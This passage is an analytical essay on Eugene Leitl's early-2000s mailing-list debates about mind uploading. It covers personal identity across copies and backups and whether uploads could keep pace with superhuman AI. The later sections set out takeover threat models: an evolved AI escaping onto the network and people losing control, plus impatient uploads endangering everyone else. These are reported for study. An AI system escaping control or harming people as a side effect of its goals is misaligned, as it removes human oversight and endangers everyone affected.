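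When Miriam English asked why anyone would need to destroy the original, Leitl answered that scanning could not reach the needed resolution otherwise. She had magnetic resonance microscopy in mind, but he thought it could not show structures smaller than a micron.

### "It's a copy of you"

In July 2001 Reason, the list member who had hoped to maintain his original brain, objected that a separate backup is only a copy, so the plan was suicide. Leitl answered that if there has been no fork, the backup is you. He dismissed the charge, joking that suicide was "much too irreversible".

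This restates his definition without defending it. Reason disagreed, and in a passage that Russell Blackford quoted, he held that continuity comes from waking up in the same body you went to sleep in. For an upload, the "body" could be the particular memory hardware it runs on. Replacing one neuron a minute seemed reasonable to him, but destructively copying half the brain and putting the copy back sounded like killing himself.

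Reason's point about the sleeper was a reply to English, who had argued that nobody is continuous anyway, since people lose consciousness every night. Her argument works against anyone who thinks survival requires unbroken awareness, but not against Reason, whose sleeper keeps the same body. English replied that she was a set of thought patterns and memories with only a tenuous connection to her body. She also argued that a backup is you in the same way that yesterday's self is, because information connects you to the backup through space and to yesterday's self through time. Blackford, a writer and philosopher, saw no way to settle the disagreement and was unwilling to upload by any rapid destructive method.

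Newstrom asked whether making a copy makes it acceptable to kill the original. He thought it did not, and Leitl agreed in cases where the original was alive.

Richard Steven Hack returned to the question of continuity on 9 March 2002, in an argument about whether a mind spread over many places would be safer from accidents. He knew of no technology that could distribute a person and preserve their identity and continuity. He wrote that replication was not identity, so it offered no survival advantage to the person copied.

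Leitl mostly mocked Hack, but he did suggest that an upload could continuously transmit a record of its changes to a distant archive. Nothing would have to come back, so the delay would not matter. When the transmissions stopped, the archive would start the stored image and give it the time and origin of the last good packet. This would preserve nearly all the information. But Leitl's scheme assumes that a restarted copy would be the same person, which Hack doubted.

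### Corbin's black box

Lee Corbin objected from the opposite side, holding that only a person's state matters, not the path leading to it. Citing a Max More story, he argued that if a set of atoms happened to match Francis Bacon's on some day in history, the result would be Bacon. He also argued that a duplicate sitting next to you resembles you more than your self of tomorrow does, so it is inconsistent to make sacrifices for one and not the other.

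Corbin did not think duplicates would share a mind, but said that someone about to be copied to both Spitsbergen and Honolulu should take a warm coat and a swimming suit, because they will be in both places. In experiments by Weaver and Turri, people consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once. Such results show how people apply the idea of a person, but they don't show who would survive.

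Corbin imagined a man who teleports into a thousand places inside a black box, where someone painlessly kills 999 of the copies and one walks out. Leitl said the survivor would be the same man, as long as the copies had no time to diverge. He imagined a box so flat that the man's worldline, his path through space and time, goes in one side and comes out the other with hardly any measurable change. No copy has had a thought of its own, so the survivor has everything the dead copies had.

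Corbin then gave the copies time to look at the wallpaper, and later a minute in the box every day. During that minute each copy has its own thoughts, so by Leitl's rule the box holds a thousand people and 999 of them die. Leitl added that someone could torture the copies, and that the survivor's good health would not lessen their pain. He objected to the killing of the others, but did not deny that the man who came out was a continuation of the man who went in.

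Corbin replied that a doomed copy is in the same position as someone about to be replaced by a one-minute-old backup, and Leitl approved of backups. Leitl conceded that the cases might be equivalent, but still refused to enter the box.

### A backup ten milliseconds old

On 29 October 2002 Leitl imagined himself as an upload whose remote backup was never more than about 10 milliseconds out of date. He took this to be roughly the shortest time in which a person can notice anything. He considered three versions:

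- **Instant death.** He sets off a nuclear bomb beside himself, which destroys his hardware within milliseconds. The backup starts, and he experiences the event as teleportation. There has been no time to fork.
- **Torture with the link open.** Someone tortures him for an hour and then kills him. The backup has recorded the hour, so he finds himself somewhere else after a harrowing experience.
- **Torture with the link cut.** The torturer first cuts the connection. The restarted copy remembers nothing after that moment and is relieved to have escaped. The original suffers for an hour and dies. They have forked, and the copy's escape does not help him.

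Leitl noted that automatically erasing the upload within a few milliseconds of losing contact would prevent the fork. But then every dropped connection would end the running copy, and an attacker could exploit that.

The first version does not meet Leitl's bit-for-bit standard. In 1997 he estimated that the model would update every millisecond, so a backup 10 milliseconds old could be ten updates behind. He ignores this gap because nobody could notice it. In practice, he counts a fork only once a person could notice a difference, although a computer could detect one sooner.

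The third version conflicts with what Leitl had written the year before. In June 2001 he said that if he died some time after his last checkpoint, he would lose the tail end of his worldline but survive. In 2002 he said that a copy restarted after the link was cut was no longer him, even if it started an hour later, when the original was already dead. In both cases, a checkpoint is followed by some more life, a death and a restart. Leitl described the first case from the point of view of the person who wakes up, and the second from that of the person about to die. He gave no rule for choosing between them, the weakness that Corbin's comparison had exposed.

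### The same person as yesterday

Bit-for-bit sameness also cannot explain how anyone remains the same person from day to day. Corbin pointed out that losing a hair or a neuron makes no difference to who you are. Leitl called the question meaningless when only one of you exists, because there is nothing to compare you with. A list member called gts (2002) went further and said that personal identity does not survive from moment to moment. By 2005 Leitl was writing that he was no longer the person he had been the year before, and that one had to look for more abstract similarities.

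Leitl therefore needed a second criterion. On 3 June 2001 he distinguished identity as a state at one moment from identity as a continuous worldline. The worldline could have gaps, as long as the loose ends would form a continuous line if someone brought them together.

Centuries could pass between freezing a brain and running its upload, but that gap need not by itself end the person's life. *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) answers the continuity objection with the example of an operation in which surgeons cool the brain and stop its blood flow for an hour. Few people would say that the patient who wakes is someone new.

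It is harder to say whether the ends match. One end is living tissue and the other is a program, so they can't be compared bit by bit. Leitl asked only that the representation be "sufficiently accurate", which makes the match a question of similarity. By his own account similarity comes in degrees, and he set no threshold. If freezing scrambles some of the synapses, we can't tell from his criterion how many the patient can lose and still be the same person.

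The criterion also doesn't limit how many continuations a dead person can have. If someone runs the scan twice with different inputs, both uploads connect equally well to the patient's last moments, but they are two people. Leitl even accepted Corbin's accidental Bacon, whose only link to the original is a matching state. So across a gap, Leitl's continuous path amounts to Corbin's criterion. Leitl and Corbin still disagreed about what anyone owes a copy that has started living its own life.

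Leitl did not claim to have proof on that point. He told Corbin that his dislike of ended forks was "a personal thing", and wrote that no definite ethical advice follows from the facts alone, because there are no absolute values. Smigrodzki (2001) had taken a similar view in *uploads, identity, etc*. He would save a cookie to eat himself the next day but would not give it to a perfect copy sitting beside him, and he thought people with different attitudes to the self could coexist without any of them being right or wrong.

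But Leitl's position was not only a personal preference. He said Corbin was free to end his own forks only if the other person had a veto. He would also object to ending a copy still in perfect lockstep, and would ask the operator to let it become a person. Ending that copy would kill nobody by his own definition, so he evidently also valued lives that had not yet begun to diverge. He left open whether destroying them was evil.

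### What philosophers make of it

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be you. Leitl said little about consciousness. He expected an emulated worm to do whatever the living worm did, but that tests only behaviour. Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one by one with exact functional equivalents. Consciousness would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced, fade without the person noticing, or remain, which he finds most plausible. Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious. If they are right, Leitl's plan fails however good the scan is.

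Chalmers calls people optimists if they think a person survives destructive uploading, and pessimists if they think the person dies. Corbin is an optimist who holds a near-extreme form of the psychological view, that survival depends on mental continuity. Reason is closer to the biological view, that a person survives only if their brain or body does. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 67% of philosophers with a psychological view thought a person would survive teleportation into new matter, compared with 12% of those with a biological view.

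Leitl gives both sides of a fork the same standing. That fits better with the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of fission, in which one person survives as two without being identical to either, than with a third theory that Leitl can sound like he supports. On that third theory, you survive as whatever continues you most closely, so an upload of a dead patient is the patient, while an upload of a living person is somebody else.

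Fission is also the best reply to the pessimists, who argue that if a scan leaves Dave alive, the upload is evidently not Dave, and killing Dave cannot turn it into him. On the fission account, Dave survives from the start as both the original and the upload, so his biological death doesn't change whether the upload is him. The account does leave an awkward dispute over which of them keeps his possessions and friends.

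Optimists reply with gradual replacement. If surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month, it is hard to name the month in which he dies. If he survives a hundred months of this, they argue, he should also survive a faster version, and eventually an instant one. Chalmers thinks the pessimist should answer that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship can survive having its planks replaced one at a time even though a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

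This is a serious problem for Leitl's "freeze, slice, scan", which has no working intermediate stages. The gradual nanomachine method he described in 1999 would largely avoid it. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but would hesitate before destructive uploading and considers gradual uploading safest. Wiley and Koene reject that preference in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015). According to the blog post *mind uploading does speed matter* (2015), they accept that one identity can split, so the prospect of several copies does not trouble them.

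Asking the upload would not settle whether it was the same person. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while one of a sceptic would probably be distressed. Emlyn made much the same point about duplicates in 2001.

For people in cryonic storage, Chalmers also raises the possibility of reviving the brain first and then uploading it gradually. This would satisfy a pessimist who accepts gradual replacement, but it requires the biological revival that Leitl hoped to avoid, and a destructive scan would permanently rule it out.

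## Could uploading let people keep pace with machine intelligence?

Leitl also wanted uploading because he expected machines to become far more intelligent than people and thought only uploads had a chance of keeping up. He argued this in several posts from 1999 and in a spring 2001 thread titled "Keeping AI at bay".

### Why lesser enhancements would not be enough

On 1 September 1999 Leitl wrote that to enhance humans, "essentially you'll need to be able to do uploads", and that anything else was comparatively insignificant. Robert Bradbury pointed to news of a gene that had made mice more intelligent. Leitl replied that even if the technique worked in people and became common, it would take 25 to 30 years to have a measurable effect. He added that each further improvement would take another two decades, and that none of this would help anyone already born.

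Bradbury expected the brain interfaces he favoured to come before uploading. He argued that brains already exist, while nobody will build the senses and controls an upload needs until there are uploads to use them. Leitl thought useful implants would require nanotechnology, and that anyone who had it could also make computer circuitry in building-sized blocks, which somebody would surely find a use for. This argument is stronger than his doubts about wiring up a brain, because even if the implants worked, the same technology would improve computers much more than it improved people.

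### Why AI would probably come first

In July 1999 Leitl wrote that it would be much easier to breed a superhuman AI than to make an upload. Such an AI would find uploading trivial, but would probably have no interest in doing "our housework for us", so people could not count on it to upload them.

Leitl gave his reasons on 1 May 2001. He argued that hardware was improving much faster than the software people wrote for it, so more and more of its capacity was going to waste. Someone might write an evolutionary program, which makes random changes to code, keeps the versions that work best, and repeats. If the program learned to use the wasted capacity and produced an AI that got onto the network, people would soon lose control. They might then die as an unintended side effect of the AI's growth.

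Leitl expected the first uploads to run many orders of magnitude slower than an evolved AI on the same machine. The brain has no clean design that a programmer could extract and rewrite, so these uploads would have to calculate what individual neurons do, which is slow and uses a lot of power. An evolved AI would fit its hardware closely. If it were a million times faster, it could do in one second what would take an upload more than 11 days.

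Leitl thought a better encoding could narrow the gap by describing how the state of the whole brain changes instead of tracking each electrical spike. But nobody knew how to do this, and working it out would take time. He therefore wanted AI researchers to "just hold the horses until we're ready", as Yudkowsky quoted him. When the writer Damien Broderick asked what "ready" meant, Leitl said he wanted to make people less vulnerable. In March 2002 he offered a list of measures, part of which survives in a reply by Atkins (2002). The list would have banned evolutionary AI experiments except on machines with no network connection.

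Other list members doubted that anyone could enforce a delay. In October 2000 Brian Atkins said there would probably be no "Turing Police" to track down all the AIs that hackers and scientists would create over the next 20 years. Hal Finney replied, correctly, that superhuman AI could easily take longer than that.

### What success would look like

In Leitl's hopeful version, AIs no longer threaten people with extinction because people have become uploads and improved their encoding until they are "indistinguishable from the threat".

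In 1999 Yudkowsky asked den Otter, a list member who hoped to be among the first uploads, why it mattered who a superintelligence had once been if everyone ended up the same. Leitl could answer that a continuous path would connect the person to the result, since continuity was one of his tests of identity, but this would not satisfy someone who wanted to preserve human character.

Leitl called the plan "iffy". The first uploads might grow impatient and refuse to wait for everyone else, "in which case we're dead meat, too". Uploading would then create the same danger it was meant to prevent, but from former humans rather than AIs.

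He also worried about people who did not want to upload. He compared uploading to a train that some would choose not to board. When it left, it would transform everything around it, including the platform, and probably kill the people still standing there. He asked whether their choice was informed, and whether others should respect it or upload them anyway, but did not say which he favoured. He suggested that people uploaded this way could have a day or two to decide whether they liked their new state, and could then choose to end their lives.

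The later choice does not make up for the missing consent. The refusers wanted to go on living in their bodies, but after a destructive scan they can choose only between life as an upload and death. Some may have refused because they believed uploading would kill them. If they were right, the person who consents afterwards is someone else.

Leitl's question about informed choice offers a better reason to intervene. Someone who does not know that the platform is about to disappear has not really chosen to die on it. But the remedy is to tell them. If they understand the danger and still refuse, others can no longer justify intervening as correcting a mistake.

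Whether forced uploading is justified also depends on who is causing the danger. If an AI is about to kill everyone, forced uploading at least resembles a rescue. If the uploads are causing the danger, they could slow down instead. Leitl would let even a copy veto its own termination, and it is hard to see why a person who has never been copied should have less say.

### The objections on the list

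Sandberg agreed that hardware was improving faster than software, but asked why software should catch up in a single jump. If chips stopped improving for a while, people would have a strong economic reason to use them better, and the gap could close gradually.

Leitl replied that the trend had lasted four or five decades. He also pointed to early experiments in which evolution had found compact, unobvious designs for reconfigurable chips, whose circuits can be rewired by software. The change might be sudden, he argued, because an evolutionary program could improve the way it generated its own mutations and could take over computers across the network. But he conceded that if some fringe method began to produce impressive results, everyone would rush to adopt it and there would be no explosion.

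Sandberg also argued that evolutionary methods do well on specialised parts but badly on ill-defined problems. He had tried evolving the mutation rules themselves and found it very hard. Leitl answered that nobody had yet tried real evolution, because researchers used tiny populations, ran them for too few generations and kept the mutation rule fixed. He argued that in biology the organisation of the genome has itself evolved, so a mutation can move a limb to another part of the body without turning it into a random mass of tissue. He called this "pure speculation" and thought a breakthrough might take several decades of hard work. That weakens his warning, since decades of slow progress would also allow more time to develop uploading.

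Damien Sullivan objected that an evolved AI would be hard to improve. He expected "a cryptic mess of intelligent code" and thought rapid self-improvement would require a clear high-level structure. Leitl replied that a large population of these messes would be rewriting themselves and the hardware they ran on. Sullivan had compared a child, who may try to move a chess piece anywhere, with a grandmaster, who considers only good moves. He maintained that selecting among higher-level ideas is faster than selecting among random changes. Leitl's reply only partly answers him, because a large population can run more trials but the trials are no better chosen.

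### Could people choose what an AI wants?

Leitl said he did not care what AIs wanted. He thought that if evolution shaped them, they would soon be powerful, growing exponentially and pursuing their own agendas. Yudkowsky thought people could design an AI's goals, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the features he believed would make an AI benevolent.

They disagreed about this because they had different views of how people would build AI. Leitl held that an AI was "too complex to be written, period", which would mean that nobody could write goals into it either. Corbin observed that an AI would not resent its makers unless someone designed resentment into it or the resentment evolved. Leitl expected AI to evolve, so this did little to reassure him.

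Yudkowsky also thought delaying AI could make things worse, because rogue groups might build it in secret. He warned that people who cannot tolerate any risk would reject a fixed 20% risk of catastrophe in favour of a gamble with a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk. That would be a bad choice, because the gamble's average risk is 59.4%. He made up these figures for illustration, and they do not show that delaying AI is such a gamble.

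Yudkowsky had been even more dismissive of uploading in July 1999. Den Otter wanted a group of people to upload simultaneously, after tests on animals and humans, so that nobody could get ahead of the others. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have arrived long before anyone could do this in secret and then upgrade 6,000 people at the same pace. He joked that even "Eugene Leitl's genetic algorithm" would have become superintelligent by then.

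Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance of being among the first six uploads at 1% at most, and the chance of a benevolent AI at 10% at least. He concluded that working on AI was ten times better. The comparison is lopsided, because the 1% is one man's chance of joining a tiny group, while the 10% is everyone's chance of a good outcome. Den Otter said the group could just as well number 6,000, and that he would not step into a machine that killed him 90% of the time.

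Yudkowsky also considered human minds too messy to survive major upgrades and said he would trust an AI more than himself. He has since become one of the best-known people warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone.

### Hanson's opposite order

The economist Robin Hanson had already explored what might happen if uploading arrived before AI in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He assumed that AI would be one of the hardest design problems people ever faced. Uploading could then come first, because people could copy a brain without understanding it, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works. Hanson therefore saw copying the brain in detail as a shortcut, although Leitl considered the need for such detail a handicap.

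The most dramatic consequences in Hanson's scenario come from copying. An upload working as a contract lawyer might agree to be copied if each copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. If even a few uploads reasoned this way, they would keep making copies until wages fell close to the lowest that any of them would accept. Many of the world's contract lawyers might then be copies of one person. But Hanson expected total wealth to rise, and he thought people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay them.

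Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that Hanson's later book on the subject is too optimistic about people who remain biological. Uploads could take all of these people's income and leave them to die out unless the uploads chose to support them. Leitl had feared much the same for the people on his platform.

In Hanson's scenario, investors pay for uploading because uploads are valuable workers. If AI can already do the work more cheaply, most of that incentive disappears. Uploading could then be harder to fund as well as less useful.

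### AI did come first

Leitl was right that AI would come before uploading. As of 2026, AI can do a wide range of difficult intellectual work, while nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. He was also right that people would not write advanced AI by hand. In April 2001 he proposed setting a measure of success, or teaching the system interactively, and letting it find the pattern of "little integers" that solved the problem. Developers now train neural networks in much this way, by adjusting billions of numbers to improve a score.

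But training normally calculates which way to change each number, instead of trying random changes as in the evolution Leitl expected. The main hardware is graphics processors and similar chips, not the evolving circuits he expected. Leitl had also imagined breeding neural networks to play chess against one another. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess in 2017 by playing against itself, but it learned through calculated adjustments.

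Sandberg's doubts about a single jump have also held up so far. Neural networks spent years out of fashion, then produced striking results and drew in the whole field, much as Leitl had conceded they might. Progress could still accelerate suddenly if AI becomes good enough at improving AI.

The change of method most weakens Leitl's claim about motives, because training favours whatever scores well, whereas natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and they are unconvinced by the current case that AI will evolve drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry continues the dispute in *What Does AI Want?*, a reply to three researchers who warn of "evolvable AI". However, a trained AI could still pursue a badly chosen goal on a huge scale, so Leitl's fear of dying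 as a side effect doesn't depend on his theory of evolution.

### Uploads as a safety plan today

Some researchers now hope that uploads could help make AI safe. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, outlined a plan to upload AI safety researchers and run them at higher speed. He thought it might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed the plan with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the host, jacobjacob, in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023).

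Davidad estimated the cost of scanning a human brain and spinal cord, which together occupy about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expansion microscopy would enlarge the tissue elevenfold in each direction, to about 1.9 cubic metres. Imaging it all in ten years would take some 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. X-ray scanning might cut equipment costs to $3 billion, but it can distinguish few kinds of molecule, so it would be enough only if researchers could infer from the shapes of cells and synapses which receptors they carry.

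The replies raised a problem that Leitl had seen in 2001. One commenter estimated that an upload would need 300,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When challenged, the commenter admitted overcounting the brain's synapses relative to the model's by a factor of ten, which reduces the estimate to 30,000 times. Another commenter thought that reverse-engineering could greatly reduce the computing power needed, because the brain may use dozens of neurons for an operation that a chip does easily. The first replied that the more one simplifies, the more the result is a nonhuman AI inspired by biology rather than an upload. This is a serious objection to Leitl's hope for better encodings, since the changes that make an upload competitive may also make it a different person.

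Davidad said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Even if they could, he did not think they would save the world. He had stopped pursuing the idea. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) reports that by July 2026 he was asking whether well-intentioned AI systems could recognise shared notions of good and defend one another.

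Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is more confident. *Upload the Human*, a March 2026 version of its home page, promises digital minds "aligned by default" because they are humans. It schedules the first human uploads for the second year of its plan, at $7 million each, starting with terminal patients and early adopters. Eon lists Sandberg and Hanson among its advisers.

A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* warned that some people are very poorly aligned with others and would remain so as uploads. Leitl's impatient uploaders could pose a danger without being unusually bad people, because they would have great power over those who had not uploaded and little reason to wait for them.

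The main objection is that uploading may take too long to develop. In 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026), an interview recorded in June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. In TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, put uploading five to ten years away and presented the company as a bet on what follows the arrival of advanced AI. The Allen Institute's estimate is longer, at a few decades. If Irving is right, uploads will come too late even on Eon's estimate. Like Leitl in 2001, Irving wants to slow AI down.

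Emulation research could also make it harder for people to keep pace with machine intelligence. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that scientists will learn to copy useful parts of the brain long before they can copy a person, and that AI companies will use those findings, so the research does harm until it succeeds completely. This argument applies to research that reveals how the brain produces intelligence. It has little force against the first step of Leitl's plan, because storing a brain doesn't show anyone how to build an AI.
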